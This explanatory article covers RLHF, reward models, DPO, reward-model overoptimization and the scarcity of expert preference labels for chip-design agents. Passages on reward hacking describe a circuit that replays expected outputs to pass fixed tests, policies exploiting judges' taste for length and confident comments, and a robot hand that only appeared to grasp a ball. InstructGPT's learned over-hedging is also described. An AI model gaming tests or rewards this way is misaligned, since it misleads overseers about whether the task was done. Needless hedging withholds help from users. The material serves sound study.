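# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the shortage of preference labels for specialised AI agents

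## Chat models, agents and the work of designing a chip

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people prefer. People rank two or more answers to the same request from best to worse, and each ranking is called a preference annotation. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had this kind of training.

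Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs many people who can tell which answer is better, at a price a developer will pay. Nearly anyone can judge an email or a recipe, but few people can judge the circuit code of a computer chip. Those few may also have to review a long series of steps by an AI agent, including its files, tool use and failed attempts, instead of a paragraph.

### One request, two answers

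Suppose a user is going to be an hour late for an interview and asks a chat model to write a message to the interviewer. Answer A apologises in a line, gives the new time and offers to come another day. Answer B has three paragraphs about the state of the railways and leaves out the new time.

Training a large language model (LLM) begins with pretraining. Developers have the model predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, and correct its internal numbers (its parameters) after each prediction. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right continuation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but the continuation may not be a reply. Given the request about the interview, the model might well produce a second request of the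 same kind, as if it were continuing a list of writing exercises.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this problem by training the model to imitate good answers to requests, which developers collect. After SFT, the model writes a message to the interviewer, but it could still write either A or B, since both look like messages. Xiao and Zhu point out that tone, style and subjective quality are hard to put into example pairs, which is one reason to add a further stage.

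That stage is reinforcement learning, which works from scores. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers or actions, and the score an answer receives is called its reward. The policy produces answers, and training shifts probability towards those that scored well. If B is at first twice as likely as A, but A receives a reward of 1 and B receives 0, repeated updates will make A more likely than B.

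The quantity that training tries to raise is the average reward, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each answer:

J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ)

Here τ stands for one complete answer, P(τ) for its probability under the policy and R(τ) for its reward. In the simplest version, the policy gradient method, the developers sample some answers and move the parameters in the direction

average of R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ)

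where ∇ log P(τ) is the change of parameters that would make answer τ more likely. Each sampled answer therefore pushes up its own probability in proportion to its reward. (Practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward first, so that answers below the average get pushed down.) Xiao and Zhu note a consequence that matters a good deal for specialised work: the formula uses only the number R(τ), so it makes no difference how anyone arrived at that number. A person can supply it, or a second model, or a program that runs tests.

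Developers ask people to compare answers because it is hard to write rules that reliably identify a good one. For a message apologising for a delay, a developer might award a point for an apology and a point for giving a time, and deduct points for length. A curt "Late. 3 pm. Sorry." would get full marks. The developer could add a rule about courtesy, but would then find another bad message that satisfied all the rules. People could write ideal messages by hand, but this is slow, and they differ in how well they write. Choosing between two messages takes a few seconds and doesn't require a definition of a good message. People often cannot state their own preferences precisely, as Xiao and Zhu observe, but they can still choose between two concrete answers. In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model to these choices so that it can score new answers without a person present.

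### From an answer to a trajectory

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task.

*Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) describes an example from the chip company NVIDIA. An agent receives a snapshot of a code repository and an objective, such as fixing a bug. It inspects files, edits the circuit code, compiles it, simulates it, reads the errors and tries again, for at most 30 turns. Then a checking program hidden from the agent tests the final code and returns pass or fail.

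In the example of the message to the interviewer, a reader can see all of answer A and judge it in well under a minute. The agent, by contrast, may have opened the wrong file on turn 4 and spent the rest of the run repairing something that was never broken. To judge which of two such runs was better, a person has to follow both and understand the repository. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes researchers moving from training on a fixed set of preferences towards reinforcement learning in environments that change as the agent acts. A fixed file of ranked answers doesn't show what the compiler would have returned if the agent had made a different edit.

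The reward also tends to come late. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formally defines agent tasks in terms of a goal in words, observations, actions such as tool calls, and a sparse reward, meaning one that arrives only at the end of the episode and only for success. In the policy gradient above, the same number is therefore applied to all thirty turns, good and bad alike. If every attempt in a batch fails, every R(τ) is zero, so the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch.

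Du and Pinckney tried three agents on 24 tasks from a public benchmark of chip-design problems. Their own agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved nine, while the coding agents Claude Code and Codex solved twelve each. On eight tasks, their agent failed all 32 attempts. They then let it call a checker up to three times during a run for a short report on partial progress, and it passed four of 32 new attempts. The model was the same, but it could find out more before the end of a run. A little of the gain could be luck, because they had picked those eight tasks for the agent's failure to pass them.

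Du and Pinckney use "pass rate" to mean the share of attempts that pass the final check, so one success in four attempts gives 25%. Other papers use the term for the share of tests that a single design passes. A design that passes three of ten tests has a pass rate of 30% in those papers, but Du and Pinckney would count it as a failure. Many papers also report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is never lower than the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

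### From specification to layout

Chip design starts with a specification, a document describing what the circuit must do. Engineers translate it into code in a hardware description language, often Verilog. The code describes how the circuit behaves, including which values it stores and when they change. Engineers often call this register-transfer level (RTL) code because it describes how data moves between registers, the small memories inside the circuit.

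Next, the engineers simulate the circuit. A testbench is a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs. If the outputs are right, the engineers run the design through a chain of programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Synthesis turns the Verilog into a network of logic gates. Place-and-route gives every gate a position and draws the wires. Final checks, called signoff, come before manufacture. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, observe that language models suit the early stages, which consist largely of text, but are mostly unsuited to the later ones, which deal with geometry and timing. A chip-design copilot, such as NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, answers engineers' questions, writes circuit code and scripts, or operates these tools.

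A layout that works correctly can still be a poor one, so engineers also judge it on power, performance (mainly speed) and area, or PPA. *CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures area in square micrometres and power in microwatts. For speed it uses slack, which is a signal's deadline minus its arrival time, on the worst path through the circuit. A signal that must arrive within 2.0 nanoseconds but takes 2.3 has a slack of −0.3 nanoseconds, and the chip will not run reliably at that clock speed.

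These numbers alone do not determine which design is better, because a design that does its calculations in parallel is often faster but larger than one that does them in turn. Xiong and colleagues use a cautious rule in which their system keeps a revised design only if at least one measure improves noticeably and none gets noticeably worse. This rule leaves many pairs of designs undecided, and whoever judges those pairs has to know what the chip is for.

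Errors cost more to fix the later they are found. If a fault makes it into the manufactured chip, the company may have to correct the design and manufacture it again, which Youngman and colleagues estimate costs millions of dollars and takes several months.

### A counter with the wrong reset

A small example shows how code can look right and be wrong. A 4-bit counter stores a number from 0 to 15 and adds one at each tick of the clock, the signal that alternates between 0 and 1 and keeps the circuit in step. A second signal, reset, sends the number back to zero. Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRL*, show a model's attempt at such a counter. With the signals renamed, its core is:

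```verilog
always @(posedge clock or posedge reset)
  if (reset)       value <= 0;
  else if (enable) value <= value + 1;
```

The word "posedge" means the moment a signal rises from 0 to 1, so the block acts when either the clock or the reset rises. The code compiles, but it passed three tests out of ten.

The problem is the phrase "or posedge reset", which makes the reset asynchronous, meaning that it takes effect without waiting for the clock. Suppose the clock rises every 10 nanoseconds, the counter reaches 7 at 20 nanoseconds, and the reset signal goes up at 23 and down again at 27. The circuit above drops to 0 at 23 and counts to 1 at 30. Without those three words, the reset is synchronous, so the circuit checks the reset signal only when the clock rises. It misses the pulse and goes from 7 to 8 at 30. The version of Teng and colleagues' counter without the three words passed every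 test.

A testbench that held the reset high across a clock tick and read the value just afterwards would get zero from both versions, so it would not reveal the difference. Xiong and colleagues stress that simulation covers only the inputs and the stretch of time that somebody chose to test. A small counter with 16 stored values and four combinations of reset and enable has 64 cases, so one can test them all. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need almost 600 years.

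The request, as Teng and colleagues print it, asks for a synchronous counter with a reset, not a synchronous reset. Engineers ordinarily call a counter synchronous if all its bits change on the same clock, and many such counters have asynchronous resets, so an engineer could fairly defend the version that failed. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the tests for this dataset, and those tests determined which version passed.

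Reset errors are common enough that studies of Verilog failures list them separately. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024), a study of a standard Verilog benchmark, includes this same confusion among the error types its software detects. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) lists missing resets as one of the main causes of failure in circuits that store values. *Qihe* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing Verilog, explains that by convention a circuit starts with a reset cycle, which puts its registers into a known state. A counter without a reset starts from whatever value its register happens to hold.

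### Few judges, and scores that mislead

Chip design is a long-tail domain, meaning that it appears rarely in general training data and has few qualified judges. Hardware description code makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to Youngman and colleagues, partly because companies keep their designs secret. Engineers who can turn an intention into a sound design are also scarce, and most of them work in a few places. A developer who wants thousands of rankings of circuit code must hire from the same small group that designs the chips.

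Judging is also slow for those who can do it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models correct and faulty Verilog modules to review without simulation. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs, which other language models had made, in 28 of 504 reviews, and artificial bugs, such as a swapped operator, in only 9 of 504. Mahmud tentatively suggests that the real bugs were harder to spot because a model had generated the code around them to look right. Human engineers may miss different bugs, but they read the same sort of code when they rank pairs.

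Most of the models picked the correct module from a pair more reliably than they classified each module alone, which fits the idea that comparing is the easier task. But comparison has a limit that isn't apparent from the message to the interviewer. One module in each of Mahmud's pairs is correct, whereas when a model fails at a hard design task, both of its attempts may be wrong. A ranking then records only which attempt is less wrong, if the judge can tell.

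Tests are the obvious alternative, but they pass some faulty designs and fail some sound ones. Youngman and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 44.2% of the designs that passed their testbench failed a formal equivalence check, which mathematically compares a design with a reference design over all inputs. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty modules among 120 that were sound and had failed only because of quirks of the simulator.

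A wrong score does more harm in training than in an examination, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the intended task better. If the tests for the counter always apply the same inputs in the same order, a module that plays back the expected outputs from a list passes them all without being able to count. Human rankings can be hacked too. If hurried judges favour neat comments and a confident explanation, the policy will produce more of both, whether or not the circuit works.

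Almost any reader can judge the message to the interviewer, but perhaps only a handful of people can judge a circuit produced by a thirty-turn run, and they are busy designing chips. Training the model therefore requires someone or something else that can tell which result is better.

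## InstructGPT: training a chat model on ranked answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained language model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Then they trained a reward model on people's rankings of the language model's answers, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher.

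The method was five years old by then. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had used it on simulated robots and Atari games, where a person watched two short clips and picked the better one. They estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or less than four seconds each, and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Ouyang's team applied the same steps to nearly anything a customer might type.

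### Forty labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers the way the researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and most had a university degree, but none had a doctorate.

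For supervised fine-tuning, the labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. Most of the prompts for ranking came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and the median prompt was only 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

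Labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Among a separate group who had produced none of it, agreement was 77.3%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the labellers' preferences overlapped considerably, but on about a quarter of comparisons a different labeller would have chosen differently. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so there is usually no record of whether labellers would have disagreed.

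The researchers generally told labellers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. That is sensible for a general assistant, because there are plenty of other prompts. But answers to a question about the reset logic of a counter would have gone unranked unless one of the forty labellers happened to know about circuits.

### From a ranking to a score

In the earlier example of the message to the interviewer, answer A gives the new time and offers another day, while B leaves out the time. Suppose the model also writes C, which gives the time but offers no other day, and D, which is a writing exercise instead of a message. A labeller ranks them A, C, B, D. This ranking contains six pairs: A beats C, B and D; C beats B and D; and B beats D. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36.

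The reward model has to turn these pairs into scores. It is a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which the developers replace the last layer, the one that picks words, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects two scores to the chance of a preference, and they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

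Here x is the request, a and b are two answers, r(x, a) is the score of answer a, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers either one is one half. If A scores 2.0 and C scores 1.0, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A to C is σ(1.0), or about 0.73.

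Training then lowers a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. For a pair in which the labeller preferred a to b, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

using the natural logarithm. For A and C this is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the labeller preferred C, the same scores would have produced a loss of about 1.31, and training would have pulled the scores together much harder. Now let B score 0.5 and D score −1.0. The six losses average about 0.23, and the largest, 0.47, belongs to C and B, which the reward model can barely tell apart.

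Ouyang and colleagues found that the six pairs are less useful than six separate judgements. When they shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised the training pairs and did worse on new ones. Each answer appears in several pairs, so the model saw the same text several times in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. To check that the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular people, they split the labellers into five groups and trained it on the choices of four groups at a time. It predicted the choices of labellers it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. That is close to how well one labeller's choices predicted another's.

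The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a request would change neither the predictions nor the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang's team had to set one by shifting them so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. The lack of a natural zero hardly matters for an email, but for a circuit it means that no particular score separates designs that work from designs that don't.

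InstructGPT's reward model gives one score to a finished answer, whereas the version for robots scored each step. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark for learning from preferences, gives the formula that Christiano's team used, in which a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. This difference matters for agents because a reward model that scores steps can, in principle, work out from comparisons of whole clips which moves were good.

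### Reinforcement learning with a leash

Once the reward model is ready, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest score, but the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. If the policy wanders off into strange text, the score may mean nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and maximised the average of

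r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here y is an answer the policy has just written, π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to it, π₀(y|x) is the probability the supervised fine-tuned model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. InstructGPT used β = 0.02.

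Suppose answer A is 60 tokens long, and training has made each token 1.5 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm is 60 × log 1.5, or about 24.3, so the penalty is 0.02 × 24.3, or about 0.49. This reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.51. Suppose another answer of the same length scores 2.2, but training has made each of its tokens three times as likely. Its penalty is about 1.32, which leaves 0.88, so A has the higher final reward despite its lower raw score.

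Ouyang's team raised this quantity with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more careful form of the policy gradient. It works through 512 prompts at a time. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. PPO also limits each update. With the team's setting, once a token has become 20% more or less likely than at the start of an update, pushing it further in the same direction brings no additional gain. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies to the total change since fine-tuning.

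Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and a reward. Forty contractors could hardly have ranked that many answers as fast as training produced them. But an episode that ends after one answer is about the easiest case for reinforcement learning, and very different from Du and Pinckney's chip-design tasks, which involve thirty turns of editing and simulation.

The first versions got worse at some older tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French, which Ouyang's team called an alignment tax. Raising β did not fully reverse these declines, but mixing some of the original next-word training into PPO reversed most of them, and the models they call InstructGPT include this addition. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

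### What people thought of the answers

Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples before the request. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had not produced any of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

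Ouyang and colleagues set out to improve what these comparisons measure, so a gain is expected. Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but not when that request was absent. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

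InstructGPT also tended to hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility, which is reasonable, but they suspect that the reward model learned to score hedging highly and so trained the policy to overdo it.

More encouragingly for specialised work, InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code, although code made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. Shown a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though the researchers describe its explanation as not quite correct. Training on ranked answers about everyday subjects had apparently taught it to respond to a question about code, but could not give it knowledge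 of code that GPT-3 lacked.

### DPO: the same pairs without a reward model

The InstructGPT recipe needs a policy, a frozen copy of it, a reward model and a value function, and the policy has to keep writing new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip much of this. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same penalised objective and first asks which policy would be the best possible. The answer is

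π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

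Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible text. But one can turn the formula round to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the loss for the reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

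loss = −log σ(β · log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β · log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)])

where a is again the preferred answer. At the start π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is one half and the loss is about 0.69. Say β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of C by 5. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives the same 0.73 and 0.31 as before. The policy's own probabilities have taken over the job of the reward scores.

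DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and the need to generate answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that DPO is simpler to code and more stable to train.

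DPO still needs a person or a program to rank the answers in each pair. It also still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO lowers the cost of training, which was already the cheap part of the work, but a company with few qualified judges still needs people to compare the answers.

### How much training a reward model can stand

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how soon this happens. Doing so with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,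 on these labels and optimised a policy against each. At every stage they could compare the small model's score, which the policy was trained to increase, with the gold score, which served as the true reward.

The small model's score went on climbing. The gold score climbed at first, then levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two curves:

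best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, without any training of the policy. R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at the beginning, and β describes how strongly it turns down later (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches a top gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse. The team settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

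Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. The downturn came later with larger reward models. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

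Their result on the quantity of data matters most where judges are scarce. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not. The gold model never contradicted itself, whereas Ouyang's labellers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of their choices, so a reward model trained on human choices may well need more data. At Christiano's pace, 2,000 comparisons would take two hours. If an engineer needed half an hour to compare two long runs by a chip-design agent, the same number would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

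The figure of 2,000 comes from one experiment on general instructions and may not hold in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A company entering a new field therefore has no formula for how many rankings to buy.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, one of the usual precautions, did not improve the true score available at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted like stopping the training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's latest answers should work better. They calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add β·d·log k to the final score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. However, the judges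 would have to compare new answers in each round.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that the curve fitted well. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the overoptimization.

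All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but a policy can exploit human judges as well as a reward model. Gao's team mention a robot hand from the 2017 work that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

### One stage among eight

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant way of training models on human preferences, with DPO gaining ground. According to Coyne, an annotator's choice may extend the developers' judgement to cases they have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public. InstructGPT's screening test, which compared candidates' rankings with the researchers', fits the first of these roles. Whether a circuit works is a matter of fact, and for matters of fact Coyne says developers should choose annotators for their expertise. That rules out most of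 the people who label chat answers.

RLHF remains common, but it is now only part of the training that follows pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a full recipe from Amazon. The recipe starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples from public datasets comes first, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. For each reinforcement learning stage, the table lists one benchmark it was meant to improve.

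| Stage | What supplies the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Automatic check of the answer | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Automatic check of the program | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Language model with a rubric | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
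| Coding agent | Tests run on the result | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| Search agent | Language model with the known answer | Seal-0 (hard fact-finding) | 48.6 | 54.0 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Most of the early stages use verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check. Chang and colleagues ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward. RLHF's reward is the easiest to game, so they put it last, where the policy has the least time to exploit it. They cite Gao's experiment as the reason for caution.

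The Rufus-Air team also uses the term RLHF more loosely than Ouyang's team did, because nobody ranked any answers for Rufus-Air. The team downloaded an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and used the reward model to score the policy's responses. They preferred this method to DPO because it scores the policy's current answers instead of a fixed set of old ones. They used the dataset's human labels only for a preliminary analysis.

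The preliminary analysis illustrates that the Bradley–Terry model has no fixed zero. Answers that people had preferred in HH-RLHF scored −4.23 on average, while answers that people had rejected in another dataset, taken from a public site for comparing chatbots, scored 12.08. This doesn't mean the rejected answers were better, because the second dataset had different prompts and far longer answers, and the scores of the two sets have no common scale.

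The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard v2, and its win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores in mathematics and instruction following, which the team monitored during the stage, changed by at most 1.3 points. The win rates are based on judgments by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and may not match human preferences. On creative writing, the final model still trailed the official release of GLM-4.5-Air, which reached 60.3%.

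Chang and colleagues report that Rufus-Air's order of stages worked, but they don't claim it is the best. They add that few developers publish enough detail for others to repeat their training, so it is hard to know how typical this division of labour is.

Their failed attempts may be more useful to a chip designer than the successful one. Training on more varied and complex prompts, from a dataset called HelpSteer3, raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, because the reward model could not score the answers consistently. Prompts for agents and prompts with many constraints were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met all the constraints. This matters for chip design because a circuit specification is largely a list of constraints. A chip company can use an existing reward model to score how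 well a reply is written, as Amazon's team did, but it would probably need rankings from its own engineers to get one that can score circuit designs.

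## ChipNeMo and ChipAlign: a chip-design assistant without chip-specific rankings

NVIDIA built a chip-design assistant without training it on engineers' rankings of its answers. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how NVIDIA further trained Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on its own documents and code. To teach the model to respond to requests, NVIDIA used a small set of examples from engineers and a much larger set of general chat data. Engineers graded the finished models, but NVIDIA used the grades only for evaluation.

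ChipNeMo answers questions about designs and internal tools, writes scripts for EDA tools, and summarises bug reports. Liu and colleagues cite internal studies in which a typical chip designer spent up to 60% of their time on debugging and checklist tasks. A designer with a question may well need to ask a colleague on another continent.

### Training on the company's files

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the next-word training of a pretrained model on text from one field. ChipNeMo was trained this way on about 24 billion tokens. More than 90% of the text was NVIDIA's internal circuit code, testbenches, design documents and bug reports, and the rest came from Wikipedia and GitHub. Circuit code made up nearly half of what the team collected, but much of it had no explanation attached. The team cut its share to about a quarter of the training text and raised the share of documentation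 from 18% to 34%, partly by training on the documents more than once.

Like the original pretraining, this stage needs no labels. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, DAPT took 20,500 GPU hours, only about 1.2% of what Meta had used for the original pretraining.

In multiple-choice tests, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 52.3% to 76.6% on 94 questions about NVIDIA's designs, but only from 67.0% to 71.7% on 227 questions about general circuit design. Llama 2's training data had presumably covered much of the general material, but it could not have included NVIDIA's specifications.

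DAPT can also damage a model. When the team made each correction to the smallest model's parameters up to 60 times larger, its average score on chip questions fell to 25.5%, from 49.8% at the usual setting. Liu and colleagues also tried DAPT on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF, and the model lost so much of its alignment that they called it useless for their intended tasks. They therefore started from the plain pretrained model and left alignment until last.

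Liu and colleagues say they trained their own model partly because sending proprietary design data to a company that runs a commercial model would be a security risk. Secrecy probably also limits who can judge the answers. OpenAI could show a customer's request for a story to forty contractors from Upwork, but NVIDIA could hardly share the design of an unreleased graphics processor that way.

### 1,430 examples from engineers

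For the alignment stage, NVIDIA's experts prepared 1,430 questions with answers: 302 about design knowledge, 480 about scripts and 648 about bug reports. The team saved experts' time on the script examples by collecting scripts already in use, having the model add explanatory comments, and asking experts to correct the comments and write a request to match each script.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team mixed these examples with 128,000 general ones, so only about 1% of the data concerned chips. They trained the model on the mixture once. When they repeated the chip examples, the model quickly overfitted and often answered chip questions with irrelevant answers from the training set. Gao and colleagues also found that repeating scarce comparisons did not make up for having too few.

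### SteerLM: ratings in place of rankings

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every example as equally worth imitating. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed a way to learn from good and bad answers alike without reinforcement learning. People first rate single answers on several scales, such as quality, humour and toxicity. An attribute model learns to predict these ratings, much as a reward model learns to predict preferences, and then rates every answer in the fine-tuning data. Lastly, the main model learns to write each answer given both the request and the ratings, by minimising

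loss = −Σ log P(y_t | v, x, y_<t)

where x is the request, v the ratings, y_t one token of the answer and y_<t the tokens before it. A bad answer is useful here because the model learns to associate it with low ratings. When an engineer later asks a question, the software adds the highest ratings for the qualities it wants, and the model writes the kind of answer that goes with them.

Take the two messages to the interviewer again, and suppose the model writes the rambling B twice as often as the concise A. Say that messages like A earn the top rating 60% of the time and messages like B 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given a top rating is

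(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.75

so asking for the top rating raises A's share from 33% to 75%. This assumes that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method has no step that explicitly makes the answers match the ratings requested, and adds further training for that purpose.

ChipNeMo's attribute model was trained on two public datasets, OASST, from the volunteer project Open Assistant, and HelpSteer. For HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The requests were general ones, such as summarising or rewriting a text, and the annotators had to pass an English assessment and a test on 35 sample answers. They rated each answer by itself, so even these judgements were not strictly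 preference annotations. Wang and colleagues preferred individual ratings because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

Liu's team used the attribute model to rate the OASST answers and the 1,430 chip examples, then trained ChipNeMo on both. The attribute model's training data included no ratings from chip engineers. The model scored the chip examples slightly lower on quality, helpfulness and correctness, although experts had written them.

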